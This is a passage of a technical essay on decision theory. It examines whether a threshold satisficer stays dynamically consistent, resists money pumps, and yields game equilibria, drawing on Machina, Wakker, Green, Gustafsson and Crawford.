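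The philosopher Edward McClennen called this policy *resolute choice*. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) describes it as picking the best plan at the start and following it throughout. Gul and Lantto's consistent agent does the same.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, prove that such an agent never wants to abandon its plan. Their agent draws lots among its options and then decides whether to abide by the draw. They define the value of switching to another option after the draw as the value the whole plan would have had if it had included that option from the start. If switching looked better after the draw, the altered plan would have been better at the start, so the original plan would not have been optimal. The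 same reasoning applies at any node of a decision tree.

The proof needs only a ranking of lotteries, not independence, betweenness, monotonicity or continuity, so it applies fully to the satisficer. For the same reason, it does not support any particular preferences. Dekel and colleagues point out that results on how dynamic consistency restricts preferences range from no restriction (Machina) through quasi-convexity (Green) and betweenness (Gul and Lantto) to expected utility (Hammond), depending on their other assumptions.

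In another of their models, taken from Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, the agent forgets the risks it has borne and reapplies its original ranking after the draw. Dekel and colleagues prove that the agent will still follow a best plan after the draw if its preferences are quasi-convex. The satisficer's preferences are quasi-convex, but it can abandon such a plan. With a threshold of 10, an even draw between a sure 30 and a sure 0 is worth 15, which is satisfactory. If the draw selects the 0, an agent judging afresh strictly prefers the 30. The proof requires that mixing a best lottery with a worse one make it worse, and quasi-convexity guarantees this only for agents that are also monotone and continuous. Under Machina's approach, the satisficer can abide by the draw, because the even chance of 30 lowers its threshold to −10.

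### The threshold at a later node

Suppose the satisficer reaches a node with probability a, and the rest of its plan has an expected value of r. At that node it is again a threshold satisficer, with the shifted threshold derived earlier:

s = t + ((1 − a)/a) × (t − r).

As before, with t = 10, an even chance of −80 elsewhere raises the threshold to 100, and an even chance of 30 lowers it to −10. Sally's threshold after a win is 10, so she turns down the 9.

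The agent can update its threshold one step at a time. If the threshold starts at 10 and a first coin toss could have given the agent 30, the threshold falls to −10. If a second toss could then have given the agent −80, the threshold rises to −10 + (−10 + 80) = 60. Calculating from the start gives the same threshold, since ½ × 30 + ¼ × (−80) + ¼ × 60 = 10.

Wakker calls resolute choice intractable because today's decision depends on everything that might have happened but did not. The satisficer partly avoids this problem because it can compress those unrealized possibilities into one number, provided its plan fixes what it would have done on the other branches.

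The satisficer doesn't need a commitment device to resist the temptation to depart from such a plan, although Robert Strotz, an economist who studied plans that people later abandon, thought an agent would need one. Suppose the satisficer forgets the past at some node, applies the threshold t afresh and strictly prefers p to the q it had planned. Then p has the higher expected value, so switching raises the expected value of the whole plan, and a satisfactory plan stays satisfactory. Switching can make the plan unsatisfactory only when the agent, judging afresh, is indifferent between p and q, as Sally is between 9 and 10, so the agent only needs a rule that settles ties in favour of the plan.

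By Wakker's account, *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) showed that under this formula, the agent's preferences at a node approach expected utility as the probability of reaching that node shrinks towards zero, provided the plan elsewhere is fixed and preferences are smooth enough.

The satisficer's preferences at such a node usually approach complete indifference instead. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 30 and t = 10. If the rest of the plan is worth 12, the threshold at a node reached with probability 1/6 is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, so every option passes. If the rest is worth 8, the threshold at any node reached with probability below 1/11 is above 30, so no option passes. Either way, the agent is indifferent among its options. Its preferences still technically fit expected utility theory, with a constant utility function. The exception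 is when the rest of the plan is worth exactly 10, because the threshold then stays at 10 however improbable the node is.

According to Wakker, Machina suggested that an agent can ignore risks from long ago if their effect has faded. The satisficer can't count on the effect fading. If one toss has lowered its threshold to −10 and the next could have given it 12, the threshold falls further, to −32. Over a long series of chance events, a consistent satisficer will tend to become indifferent among all the options it still has.

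### One family of models throughout the tree

Sarin and Wakker's sequential consistency also concerns how preferences at different nodes fit together. It requires an agent that folds back to use the same family of models throughout, though the agent may use different members of the family at different stages. Their reason for this requirement is that someone who accepts a family's axioms would not want folding back to produce overall preferences that violate them.

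The satisficer does not meet the requirements for folding back, even though it is a threshold satisficer at every node and only the threshold changes. Folding back also requires that the ranking at a node not depend on what other branches yield, and the shifted threshold does depend on that.

That requirement explains why Sarin and Wakker find that betweenness agents who fold back can depart from expected utility only at the first stage. A betweenness agent's utilities may vary with overall value. Other branches affect that value, so if the utilities at a later node varied with it, the ranking there would depend on those branches. The utilities and the later probabilities must therefore be the same at every overall value, and only the weights on the first-stage branches can vary.

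In their example, the agent takes a plain average of the outcomes on each of two branches and then combines the averages. The weight on the first branch falls from two thirds to one third as the whole plan gets better. *Weighted utility* is a narrower betweenness family in which the utilities vary with the level but the probabilities do not. It does not allow this, and the agent has to maximize expected utility throughout.

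Machina's approach needs no such restriction. If p and q are equally good at a node when combined with the rest of the plan, then the two whole plans are equally good. Mixing p and q at the node mixes those plans, so by betweenness any mixture is equally good too. Any agent that satisfies indifference betweenness at the start therefore satisfies it at every later node, as long as the rest of the plan stays fixed.

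### Who may use the surplus?

Often the rest of the plan is not fixed, because it contains choices too. Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two nodes, each offering 18 or 4, and the threshold is 10:

| | Take 18 after tails | Take 4 after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take 18 after heads | 18 | 11 |
| Take 4 after heads | 11 | 4 |

If the agent expects to take 18 after tails, its threshold after heads is 2, so 4 is enough. Likewise, if it expects to take 18 after heads, 4 is enough after tails. But if it relies on the other node's surplus at both nodes, it can take 4 at each and so get 4 for certain. This is the same failure of dynamic programming solvability, but for an agent that takes past risks into account.

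Wakker distinguishes two ways to treat choices at a node the agent did not reach. Under *committed updating*, the agent assumes it would have followed its original best plan there. Under *strategic updating*, the agent assumes, separately for each option it now considers, that it would have made whichever choice there goes best with that option.

In his example, a coin flip determines which of two menus a consumer faces. After heads, the consumer can take an even chance of $112, an even chance of $100 or a sure $40. After tails, only the last two are available. The consumer gives extra weight to certainty, but the best plan is still to gamble on $112 after heads and on $100 after tails. Committed and strategic updating differ on which option is second best after heads. Committed updating keeps the plan to gamble after tails and ranks the $100 gamble second. Strategic updating ranks the sure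 $40 second, because without the $112 gamble the consumer would have planned to take $40 after either result. Wakker prefers strategic updating because an option's value then does not depend on the other options on the same menu.

Strategic updating can lead the satisficer to carry out an unsatisfactory plan. It sets the threshold at 2 after either heads or tails, so 4 passes at both nodes. Wakker proves that an option is best under strategic updating exactly when it belongs to some best plan. Taking 4 after heads belongs to one satisfactory plan and taking 4 after tails to another, but no satisfactory plan contains both.

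Committed updating avoids the trap only if the original plan has little surplus. If the plan was worth 18 after heads and 4 after tails, the thresholds are 16 and 2, so an option worth 4 meets the threshold only after tails. If the plan was worth 18 at both nodes, both thresholds are 2, so an option worth 4 meets them both and the problem returns.

Wakker notes that in Machina's examples, stochastic dominance determines what the agent would have done at the other node. The same would be true here for a monotone agent, which would always take 18 over 4. But the satisficer is not monotone, so we can't use dominance to infer what it would have done.

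The agent therefore needs a joint plan that fixes in advance which node may use the surplus. One way is to give each node a target, so that the targets' average, weighted by the chance of reaching each node, equals t. A branch without a choice is included in the average at the value it yields. The agent then accepts any option that meets its node's target, and if the chosen option at every node does so, the plan is satisfactory. Targets of 16 after heads and 4 after tails let the agent take 4 after tails but not after heads, and targets of 10 and 10 require 18 at both. No set of targets allows 4 at both nodes, because both targets would have to be 4 or less and so could not average 10.

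### Outcomes that can no longer happen

Many people will still object that the agent's behaviour depends on things that can no longer happen. Suppose two satisficers face the earlier choice between 12 and 8. Both have the same options, but the one that was simply offered the choice accepts only 12, while the one that would have received 30 if a coin had landed differently will accept 8.

Machina replies that the second agent, unlike the first, has borne a risk. This is persuasive for people who feel disappointed or relieved by what they missed. Gul and Lantto accept this reply only in part, so they propose weak consequentialism, which the satisficer violates in the tree with the −80.

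The satisficer also can't appeal to disappointment, since its utilities don't depend on what else might have happened. Taking past risks into account lets it apply its threshold consistently to whole plans, but doesn't give it a reason to limit the average instead of the outcomes.

Wakker discusses a related complaint about "vacuous promises". An agent can justify a poor choice by saying that it would have chosen well if the coin had landed the other way, and nobody can check. He replies that the complaint relies on consequentialist intuitions, which a resolute chooser has already rejected. I would add that the promise has to be true to justify a satisficer's choice, but the agent can make it whichever way the coin lands. The difference shows over many tosses, because an agent that takes 18 after heads and 4 after tails averages about 11, while one that makes the excuse every time gets 4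 every time.

### A conflict with backward induction

In games, other players have to predict what the agent will do, usually by backward induction. *Subgame perfection* extends this idea by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply in every subgame, treated as a game of its own. Dekel and colleagues show that Machina's approach conflicts with this requirement. They describe a game in which only one of the two players maximizes expected utility. The game is essentially one of perfect information, yet it has three equilibria that survive a small chance of mistakes by the players (*trembling-hand perfect* equilibria).

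A game with a satisficer shows how the conflict arises. The satisficer's threshold is 10. If a fair coin lands tails, it gets 30 and the game ends. If the coin lands heads, an expected-value maximizer decides whether to enter or stay out, and if it enters, the satisficer chooses between 12 and 8:

| After heads | Satisficer gets | Maximizer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Maximizer enters, satisficer takes 12 | 12 | −5 |
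| Maximizer enters, satisficer takes 8 | 8 | 5 |

If the satisficer considers the last choice on its own, it takes a satisfactory 12 over an unsatisfactory 8, so the maximizer stays out. But if it also counts the 30 it could have won, its two plans are worth 21 and 19 when the maximizer enters. Both are satisfactory, so it is willing to take 8. It is then also an equilibrium for the maximizer to enter and the satisficer to take 8, since neither player can do better by changing its strategy.

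Both equilibria survive when mistakes are possible. In the second, the maximizer stays out but might enter by accident. The satisficer is then very unlikely to reach its node, and the rest of its plan is worth about 20, so its threshold at that node is far below 8.

Dekel and colleagues remark that one could naturally call such equilibria subgame perfect, because Machina derives the later preferences from the original ones. On that reading, 8 is a best reply in the subgame. But the maximizer can't work this out from the subgame alone. It has to know about the coin and the 30, and even then it can't be sure that the satisficer will take 8, because the satisficer is indifferent between 8 and 12.

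## Can a series of trades leave it worse off?

A series of trades can leave the satisficer worse off if it accepts swaps between things it ranks as equally good. Two such swaps can take it from a sure 10 to an even chance of 10 or 0. This can't happen if it accepts only swaps that it strictly prefers.

### Green's outsider

Economists used to defend expected utility by saying that anyone who violates independence could be led to "make book against himself" by accepting a series of bets that together lose money. Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, notes that people often quoted this argument but apparently nobody had written it out, and he works out how much of it is true. Dekel cites his result to link quasi-convexity with dynamic consistency.

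In Green's model, an agent holds an amount of money, which may be certain or random. An outsider who knows the agent's preferences can resolve a lottery in stages, so that the agent learns part of the result before the rest. At any stage, the outsider can also offer to swap the agent's current holding for another lottery. The agent accepts every swap it weakly prefers and ignores branches it did not reach. A series of swaps is harmful if, viewed from the start, the agent's original holding stochastically dominates the lottery it ends up with.

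Green assumes that preferences are continuous and that the agent strictly prefers dominating lotteries, which is the monotonicity that the satisficer lacks. Under these assumptions, he proves that:

- If an agent satisfies independence, no series of swaps can harm it.
- If an agent violates independence, there is some random starting wealth from which the outsider can harm it. If he can also observe how that wealth turns out, he can arrange never to lose and sometimes to gain.
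- If the starting wealth is certain, the agent is safe exactly when its preferences are quasi-convex.

Green concludes that the argument strongly supports quasi-convexity but gives independence only qualified support, because an agent with quasi-convex preferences can lose only if it starts with particular gambles, which it may never own.

To see why quasi-convexity is necessary, suppose an agent ranks a mixture above both of its components, as Alice does with her two gambles. The outsider sells the agent the mixture for a sure amount that the agent considers exactly as good. He then draws one of the components and buys it back for its certainty equivalent. Both certainty equivalents are below the original amount, so the agent is certain to lose.

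The proof that quasi-convexity is sufficient follows the agent's holdings forward from a sure amount w:

1. The agent swaps w for a lottery L that is at least as good.
2. L is a mixture of the lotteries that may remain after its first stage. By quasi-convexity, at least one of these is at least as good as L, and therefore as w.
3. If the outsider offers a swap for that lottery, the agent accepts only something at least as good. The same reasoning applies at each later stage, so the agent has a positive chance of finishing with a lottery at least as good as w.
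4. By strict monotonicity, that final lottery must offer some chance of more than w, so w does not dominate the overall result.

Step 4 omits the case where the final lottery is w for certain. The theorem still holds in this case, but the proof also needs monotonicity. If no branch can end above w, then no branch of L is better than w. For a monotone and continuous agent with quasi-convex preferences, any branch worse than w would then have made L worse than w, so the agent would have refused the first swap.

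### From a sure 10 to an even chance of 10 or 0

Suppose the satisficer's threshold is 10 and it owns a sure 10. The outsider offers to exchange this for a fair coin that pays 20 on heads and 0 on tails. The coin's expected value is 10, which is satisfactory, so the satisficer is indifferent and accepts. If the coin lands heads, the outsider offers 10 in place of the 20. Both are satisfactory, so the satisficer accepts again. If the coin lands tails, the satisficer is left with 0.

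The agent now has an even chance of 10 or 0, which a sure 10 dominates. It is also worse off by its own ranking, because it started with a satisfactory lottery and ended with one with an expected value of 5.

The satisficer's preferences are quasi-convex, so Green's theorem would have protected it from such a loss if they were also monotone. The first three steps of the proof hold. After heads, the satisficer has something as good as its original 10. Step 4 fails because it has exactly 10 after heads, with no chance of more, and 0 after tails. The satisficer accepted the coin toss because it can rank a mix of a good result and a bad one as highly as the good one alone.

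A single swap could not have done this damage, because every lottery that a sure 10 dominates has an expected value below 10, and the satisficer would have refused it if the outsider had offered it directly. A satisficer that starts with a sure 30 will swap it for a sure 10, so the outsider needs no coin in that case. It will also swap a sure 9 for a sure 0. These swaps are harmful in Green's sense, but the satisficer does not consider itself worse off.

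If the coin lands heads, the agent has a sure 10 again and the outsider can start over. After five rounds, the agent has a 1 in 32 chance of still having its 10.

Quasi-convexity still gives the satisficer some protection. A satisfactory lottery has at least one satisfactory branch, and on that branch the agent accepts only satisfactory swaps. An agent that starts with a satisfactory lottery therefore keeps some chance of getting at least 10. The outsider can make that chance as small as he likes, but can't reduce it to zero.

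### Starting from a gamble

Now suppose the agent holds a gamble that pays 12 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Its expected value is 6, which is unsatisfactory. The outsider offers to raise the 12 to 30. The new gamble is worth 15, so the agent strictly prefers it and accepts. If the coin lands heads, the outsider offers 11 in place of the 30, and the agent, which is indifferent, accepts. The agent ends up with 11 on heads and 0 on tails, which is 1 less on heads than its original gamble and the same on tails.

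The example follows Green's construction. An agent that violates independence may rank two lotteries as equally good, as the satisficer ranks 12 and 30, but prefer one once each is mixed with a third, here a sure 0. The outsider finds an agent that owns the worse mixture and swaps it for the better one. Once the draw has ruled out the third lottery, he swaps back. Green's outsider profits by charging a small fee for the first swap, which the agent pays because it strictly prefers the new mixture. With the satisficer, he can also profit from the swap back, because the agent would accept anything down to 10.

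The outsider's gain is risk-free only because he ties his offers to the agent's own coin. If he had to use a separate coin, he would receive 12 or 0 on one toss and pay 11 or 0 on the other. He would still gain 0.5 on average, but he would lose 11 a quarter of the time.

The satisficer loses nothing by its own ranking in this example, because the original and final gambles are both unsatisfactory. The example is therefore weaker evidence against its preferences than the one that starts with a sure 10.

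Green's theorem that independence makes an agent safe also depends on monotonicity. He states independence as a condition on indifference, and a satisficer whose threshold equals the highest utility meets that condition. If both are 30, the satisficer ranks a sure 12 and a sure 0 as equally good, so it will give up the 12 for the 0.

### Trading only on strict preference

Suppose instead that the satisficer accepts a swap only if it strictly prefers what it would receive. Each swap then replaces a holding whose expected value is below t with one whose expected value is at least t, so it raises the expected value of what the satisficer holds at that point. Since the satisficer has a positive chance of reaching that point, the swap also raises the expected value of the whole lottery as seen from the start. Resolving part of a lottery without a swap leaves that overall expected value unchanged.

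From any starting lottery, any series of such swaps therefore leaves the agent with a lottery of higher expected value. A dominated lottery always has a lower expected value than the lottery that dominates it, so the agent can't end up with a lottery dominated by the one it started with. This requires only that the satisficer's strict preferences never contradict an expected-value maximizer's.

In the earlier examples, such an agent keeps its sure 10, since the coin is only equally good. If it starts with a gamble that pays 12 or 0, it accepts one that pays 30 or 0 in exchange, but if it wins the 30, it refuses to give it up. The outsider can profit in Green's way only if the agent makes a swap when it is indifferent between the two options.

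*Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009), another LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It distinguishes ordinary money pumps, in which some trades may be between things the agent ranks equally, from *strict* ones, in which the agent prefers every trade. According to the post, an agent with complete and transitive preferences is open to strict pumps that use lotteries only if its preferences are "strictly dependent", meaning that it prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and D, although it strictly prefers B to A and D to C. The satisficer never does this, because if it strictly prefers B to A and D to C, then B and D are both satisfactory, and so is any mixture of them.

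Armstrong says the distinction usually doesn't matter, because a trader can add a small gift to any indifferent trade to make it attractive, then recover the gifts later. He makes an exception for "odd preference systems", and the satisficer has one. If the trader adds 1 to his offer of 11, the satisficer still ranks the offer equal to the 30.

Agents with Allais preferences can lose even if they strictly prefer every swap. Suppose the disappointment-averse agent described earlier owns a 25 per cent chance of 10, with 0 otherwise, which it values at 1.43. The outsider offers a 20 per cent chance of 13, which it values at 1.44, so it accepts. The outsider then resolves the new lottery in two stages, with a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage and then an 80 per cent chance of winning the 13. If the agent reaches the second stage, it values its holding at 8.67, so it swaps it for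 a sure 9. Overall, it has traded a 25 per cent chance of 10 for a 25 per cent chance of 9.

The agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Starting with a sure amount | Starting with a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximizer | safe | safe |
| Disappointment-averse agent | safe | can lose, even if it strictly prefers every swap |
| Satisficer that may swap when indifferent | can lose | can lose |
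| Satisficer that swaps only on strict preference | safe | safe |

### Making an option slightly worse

Green's agent considers each offer as it comes. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that exploitation is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows all the offers in advance, since anyone can lose to a trader who knows more. The agents in the book therefore plan by backward induction.

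The book's money pump for independence targets an agent that prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. The agent owns the mixture of B and C, and knows that if the draw selects B, the outsider will offer to swap it for A. It foresees that it would accept, which would in effect give it the mixture of A and C, so it pays a small fee at the start to prevent the offer. It ends up with its original mixture minus the fee, although it could have kept the mixture for free by refusing both to pay the fee and to make the swap.

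The satisficer never reverses a strict preference, so this argument does not apply to it directly. Gustafsson derives a reversal from other violations of independence by *souring* an option (making it slightly worse, for example by attaching a fee).

The satisficer strictly prefers 12 to 8 but is indifferent between them when each is mixed evenly with 30. The book assumes that some soured version of the 12 is worse than 12 but better than 8, and that it remains worse than 12 when both are mixed with 30. Since the mixtures containing 12 and 8 are equally good, the mixture containing the soured 12 is worse than the one containing 8. This reverses the satisficer's preference for the soured 12 over 8 on their own.

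The satisficer does not meet the first assumption. Because it sorts options into only two classes, no fee can put an option strictly between two others. For example, a fee of 1 reduces the 12 to 11, which is still as good as 12, while a fee of 3 reduces it to 9, which is as bad as 8.

The derivation for broken indifference fails too. The satisficer ranks 30 and 12 as equally good but prefers an even chance of 30 or 0 to an even chance of 12 or 0. The book can turn this into a reversal only if slightly reducing the 30 makes it worse than 12, but the satisficer still ranks a sure 29 as equal to 12.

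The same decision tree can still lead the satisficer to pay a fee. Suppose it owns a coin that pays 30 on heads and 0 on tails, and knows that the outsider will offer to buy the 30 for 12 if the coin lands heads. The outsider will withdraw this offer for a fee of 1, payable whichever way the coin lands.

| Plan | Result | Expected value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 29 or −1 | 14 | satisfactory |
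| Don't pay, then refuse the 12 | 30 or 0 | 15 | satisfactory |
| Don't pay, then accept the 12 | 12 or 0 | 6 | unsatisfactory |

After heads, the satisficer would be indifferent between 30 and 12, so it can't rule out accepting the 12. Gustafsson applies a rule called *dominance backward induction*, which roughly forbids an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. If the satisficer doesn't pay, it might end up with an unsatisfactory lottery, and it could not do better than the satisfactory one it gets by paying. The rule therefore requires it to pay 1 to avoid the risk created by its later indifference.

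This is consistent with the result on strict preference. The satisficer is indifferent between its original coin and the same coin minus the fee, and it pays only because it might later accept the 12. An agent that swaps only on strict preference knows it will keep the 30, so it has no reason to pay.

### Can it simply refuse?

A defender of the satisficer can point out that indifference never requires it to trade. Gustafsson makes a related distinction between *forcing* money pumps, in which the agent is rationally required to cooperate at every step, and *non-forcing* ones, in which it may cooperate throughout but is free to refuse at some step. He thinks non-forcing pumps are implausible as ways to make money, because the agent may keep something the exploiter wanted back.

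How much this matters depends on the scheme. Suppose the satisficer accepts the first swap and then agrees to swap back with probability q after heads. If it started with a sure 10, the outsider gains 10 on tails and loses 10 on heads if the agent keeps the 20. His average gain is 5q, so he profits on average whenever q is above zero. If the agent started with a gamble between 12 and 0, the outsider gains 1 when it gives up the 30 for 11 and loses 18 when it keeps the 30. He then profits on average only if q is above 18/19, or about 95 per cent. If the agent settles ties by tossing a coin, q is 1/2, and the outsider gains an average of 2.5 on the first scheme and loses an average of 4.25 on the second.

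Whether the outsider would make money is a separate question from whether the preferences are rational. Gustafsson argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational but no single choice in it is, the agent's preferences or beliefs must be at fault. In the scheme that starts with a sure 10, the satisficer knows the odds and its ranking permits each swap, so on this view the ranking is at fault.

The satisficer can protect itself by adding a rule for ties. If the rule is to keep what it has, it trades only on strict preference, and no series of swaps can harm it. But it then also turns down a sure 30 when it has a sure 10. The rule also gives no guidance when the agent has nothing to keep, as with Sally on the game show if neither the 9 nor the 10 counts as already hers. A rule that favours the higher expected value has neither problem, but it makes the agent behave exactly like a maximizer.

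Gustafsson objects that a tie-breaking rule is not enough, because violating the rule later would not be irrational if the two options are equally good. He concludes that the agent should take precautions even if it is certain to follow the rule. For the satisficer, this would mean paying 1 to prevent a swap that it knows it will refuse. This is hard to accept, because an agent planning ahead should consider what it will actually do, and it can predict that from a reliable rule even if other rules would have been equally rational. The rule therefore protects the satisficer, although its preferences alone do not.

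### Exploitability without independence

The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) mainly argues that an agent can violate independence and remain consistent by giving up consequentialism. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians found they could drop without contradiction. According to the post, a resolute agent that violates independence is immune to money pumps because it sticks to its plan when a trader makes an offer partway through.

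For the satisficer, this is only partly true. If it is resolute and starts with a sure 10, it follows only plans with an expected value of at least 10, and a sure 10 dominates none of the resulting lotteries. After winning the 20, it refuses to swap it for 10 because it still counts the risk it took of getting 0. But if it starts with a sure 30, swapping that for a sure 10 is one of its best plans. Resolute choice keeps the satisficer's expected value from falling below its threshold, but lets the outsider take everything above it. If no satisfactory plan is available, the satisficer doesn't object to any swap.

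The post originally claimed that sophisticated agents, which predict their later choices and plan around them, are also immune. In a comment, Elliott Thornley objected that such an agent sometimes has to settle for a plan that is worse than another from the start, and so can pay to keep something it could have kept for free. The post's author agreed and added a note. The satisficer that pays 1 to avoid an offer of 12 for its 30 is an example of such an agent.

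Thornley also cited Gustafsson's argument against resolute choice. A resolute agent that acts against its preferences when the time comes seems irrational. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, that does nothing to defend the earlier ones. The post's author replied that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events from the beginning, so it neither acts against them nor changes them.

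The satisficer can avoid the dilemma without that reply. Departing from a satisfactory plan can make the outcome unsatisfactory only if the agent, when it evaluates its options anew, is indifferent between departing and continuing, as it is between 10 and the 20 it has won. It can therefore keep its plans satisfactory without ever choosing an option it likes less. But this gives it no reason to refuse to trade a sure 30 for a sure 10, since a monotone agent refuses because 30 is better.

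## Is it indifferent to randomizing, and do games between such agents have equilibria?

The satisficer is indifferent to tossing a coin between two options it ranks as equally good, as betweenness requires. It also accepts some gambles between a good option and a bad one. Games between satisficers always have equilibria, although the usual proof does not cover these games. They often have far more equilibria than the same games between expected-value maximizers.

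### Tossing a coin between equally good options

If an agent satisfies indifference betweenness, a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either option. The agent therefore has no reason to give anything up to get or avoid the toss.

Machina gives an example of a preference that this excludes. A mother has two children and one indivisible treat. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Her preferences are not quasi-convex, because she ranks a mixture above both of its components.

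Her preference also creates a problem after the toss. Dekel and colleagues say of such cases that someone who preferred a toss beforehand may prefer another once the coin has picked a winner. The problem is worse if the mother slightly favours one child, because she will not want to hand over the treat when the other child wins. Machina replies, as he does for borne risks in general, that the loser has already had a chance and the mother's preferences after the toss should reflect that.

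Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss a similar case devised by Peter Diamond and explain the preference by the value of having a chance. A 50% chance of the treat may be worth more than half as much as the treat. If the treat is worth 10 to each child and a 50% chance is worth 6, the toss is worth 12 in total and a direct gift only 10. They consider this preference permissible but not rationally required. Gul and Lantto suggest that such cases may matter less for a theory of rational choice under risk, because they depend on fairness and an indivisible prize.

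A satisficing mother who assigns 10 to either child's getting the treat also assigns 10 to a coin toss between them, so she is indifferent among the three options at any threshold. She could favour the toss only if the outcomes included how the child got the treat. If a treat won in a fair toss is worth 12 to her, a treat given directly is worth 10, and her threshold is 11, she strictly prefers the toss. This doesn't violate betweenness, because the toss now yields different outcomes from the two direct gifts and is no longer a mixture of them.

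People can also seem to dislike coin tosses for reasons unrelated to their attitude to risk. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) cites a result by David Kreps and Evan Porteus about agents who must make another decision before they learn a lottery's outcome. Suppose a family values the beach and the mountains at 10 each, but a holiday with the wrong clothes at only 4. If a coin decides the destination after they have packed, the expected value is 7. A family of satisficers with a threshold of 10 would accept either destination but reject the toss. Their ranking still satisfies betweenness, because the lottery they reject includes the chance of having the wrong clothes.

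### How much of a bad option it accepts

Now let A be satisfactory and B unsatisfactory. The earlier formula for the smallest chance of A that keeps a mixture satisfactory also limits the chance b of B:

b ≤ (E(A) − t) / (E(A) − E(B)).

If A is worth 20, B is worth −80 and the threshold is 10, the limit on B's probability is 10/100, or 10 per cent. At that limit, the mixture is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−80) = 10, so the satisficer ranks it as equal to a sure 20.

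| Value of B | Largest acceptable chance of B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −80 | 10% |
| −980 | 1% |

In every row, the expected value of the mixture at the limit is 10 below A's, which is A's whole surplus over the threshold. A larger surplus allows a larger chance of B. If A is worth 100, the satisficer accepts up to an even chance of −80. So whenever the alternative is above the threshold, the satisficer accepts some chance of a bad outcome, however bad it is, and the threshold only limits how large that chance can be.

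An agent that prefers A to B and satisfies strict betweenness, such as an expected-value maximizer, accepts no chance of B when it can have A. Agents with strictly quasi-concave preferences may include a worse option in a mixture, but for a different reason from the satisficer's. Crawford compares them to consumers who like variety. Such an agent has a favourite proportion, and as one option improves while the other stays the same, its probability of picking the improving option rises gradually from zero to one. An agent with strictly quasi-convex preferences instead switches abruptly from one option to the other, and would pay a fee to avoid randomizing between equally good ones. The satisficer has no favourite proportion. If A is worth 20 and B is worth −80, it is equally content with any chance of B from zero to 10 per cent.

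Experiments have found both of these attitudes to randomizing. Crawford reports that Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a mixture of them. They found that 45 per cent of the observations were inconsistent with expected utility, and these split 59 to 41 between a taste for mixing and an aversion to it. The result is hard to apply to satisficers, because someone who is indifferent among all three lotteries but has to rank them can put the mixture anywhere.

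### Abiding by the draw

A player in a game may need to randomize to be unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each available action, and a random draw then selects one. This raises the question of whether the player will take the selected action.

Dekel and colleagues call a mixed strategy dynamically consistent if, whichever action the draw selects, the player regards it as at least as good as every other action. They show that players who judge afresh after a draw and have quasi-convex preferences carry out their mixed strategies in any *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies such that no player would be better off changing only their own.

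As before, the result does not apply to the satisficer, whose preferences lack the continuity and strict monotonicity that the result assumes. An even draw between 20 and 0 has an expected value of 10, so a satisficer with a threshold of 10 may find the draw optimal, yet refuse the 0 if the draw selects it.

If at least one action is satisfactory, a satisficer that judges afresh after a random draw is certain to carry out the result only if every action the draw might select is satisfactory. This agent accepts the 10 per cent chance of −80 beforehand but will refuse the −80 if the draw selects it. If no action is satisfactory, the agent regards all of them as equally bad and will carry out the result of any draw.

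Refusing always raises the expected value of the satisficer's plan, because it replaces an unsatisfactory action with a satisfactory one. In the example, always taking the 20 raises the value from 10 to 20, and the satisficer ranks this outcome as equal to the original draw. But if the mother who favours one child refuses to give the treat to the other child, she ends up giving it directly to the favourite, which she had ranked below the toss.

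Refusing to randomize is therefore harmless for an agent on its own. In a game, it changes the probabilities on which the other players based their choices, so it can upset an equilibrium.

### Crawford's game without an equilibrium

Crawford shows that a game may have no Nash equilibrium if a player dislikes randomizing. Suppose Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Column pays Row $2 if both choose heads and $1 if both choose tails. Otherwise, nobody pays.

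No pair of definite choices is stable. If the choices match, Column would rather switch, and if they differ, Row would. Both players must therefore randomize in any equilibrium. If both maximize expected money, each chooses heads with probability one third. Against Column's strategy, Row expects ⅔ of a dollar from either heads or tails, so Row is willing to randomize.

But suppose Row has strictly quasi-convex preferences. Even if Column's strategy makes heads and tails equally good for Row, Row strictly prefers choosing one of them outright to any mixture of the two. Row therefore never randomizes, so there is no equilibrium.

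The amounts must differ for this argument to work. If both are $1 and Column tosses a fair coin, Row has a 50% chance of getting $1 whatever Row does, so even a player who dislikes randomizing has no reason to avoid it. Crawford uses a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern to argue that such exceptions are extremely rare.

Crawford proposes a wider concept, *equilibrium in beliefs*, in which players need not be uncertain about their own choices. Row may already have decided on heads, as long as Column doesn't know this. Each player must give weight only to strategies that are *best replies* for the other player, meaning that no other strategy does better given that other player's beliefs. Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous.

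Betweenness solves the original problem without this wider concept. A player whose preferences satisfy betweenness and who finds heads and tails equally good is willing to mix them in any proportion, including the one needed to keep the other player indifferent. More generally, quasi-concavity makes the set of best replies convex. Crawford shows that under quasi-concavity his equilibria in beliefs are the same as Nash equilibria.

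### Why the usual proof fails for satisficers

The standard existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem. If we assign each combination of strategies the players' best replies to it, an equilibrium is a combination that is among its own best replies. The theorem guarantees that one exists if three conditions hold:

- Each player always has at least one best reply.
- Each set of best replies is convex.
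- The best replies have no sudden gaps. If a sequence of strategies by the other players converges to a limit, and a sequence of best replies to them converges too, the limit of the replies must be a best reply to the limit of the strategies.

The satisficer meets the first two conditions. It always has a best reply because it sorts lotteries into only two classes, and its best replies form a convex set because both classes are convex.

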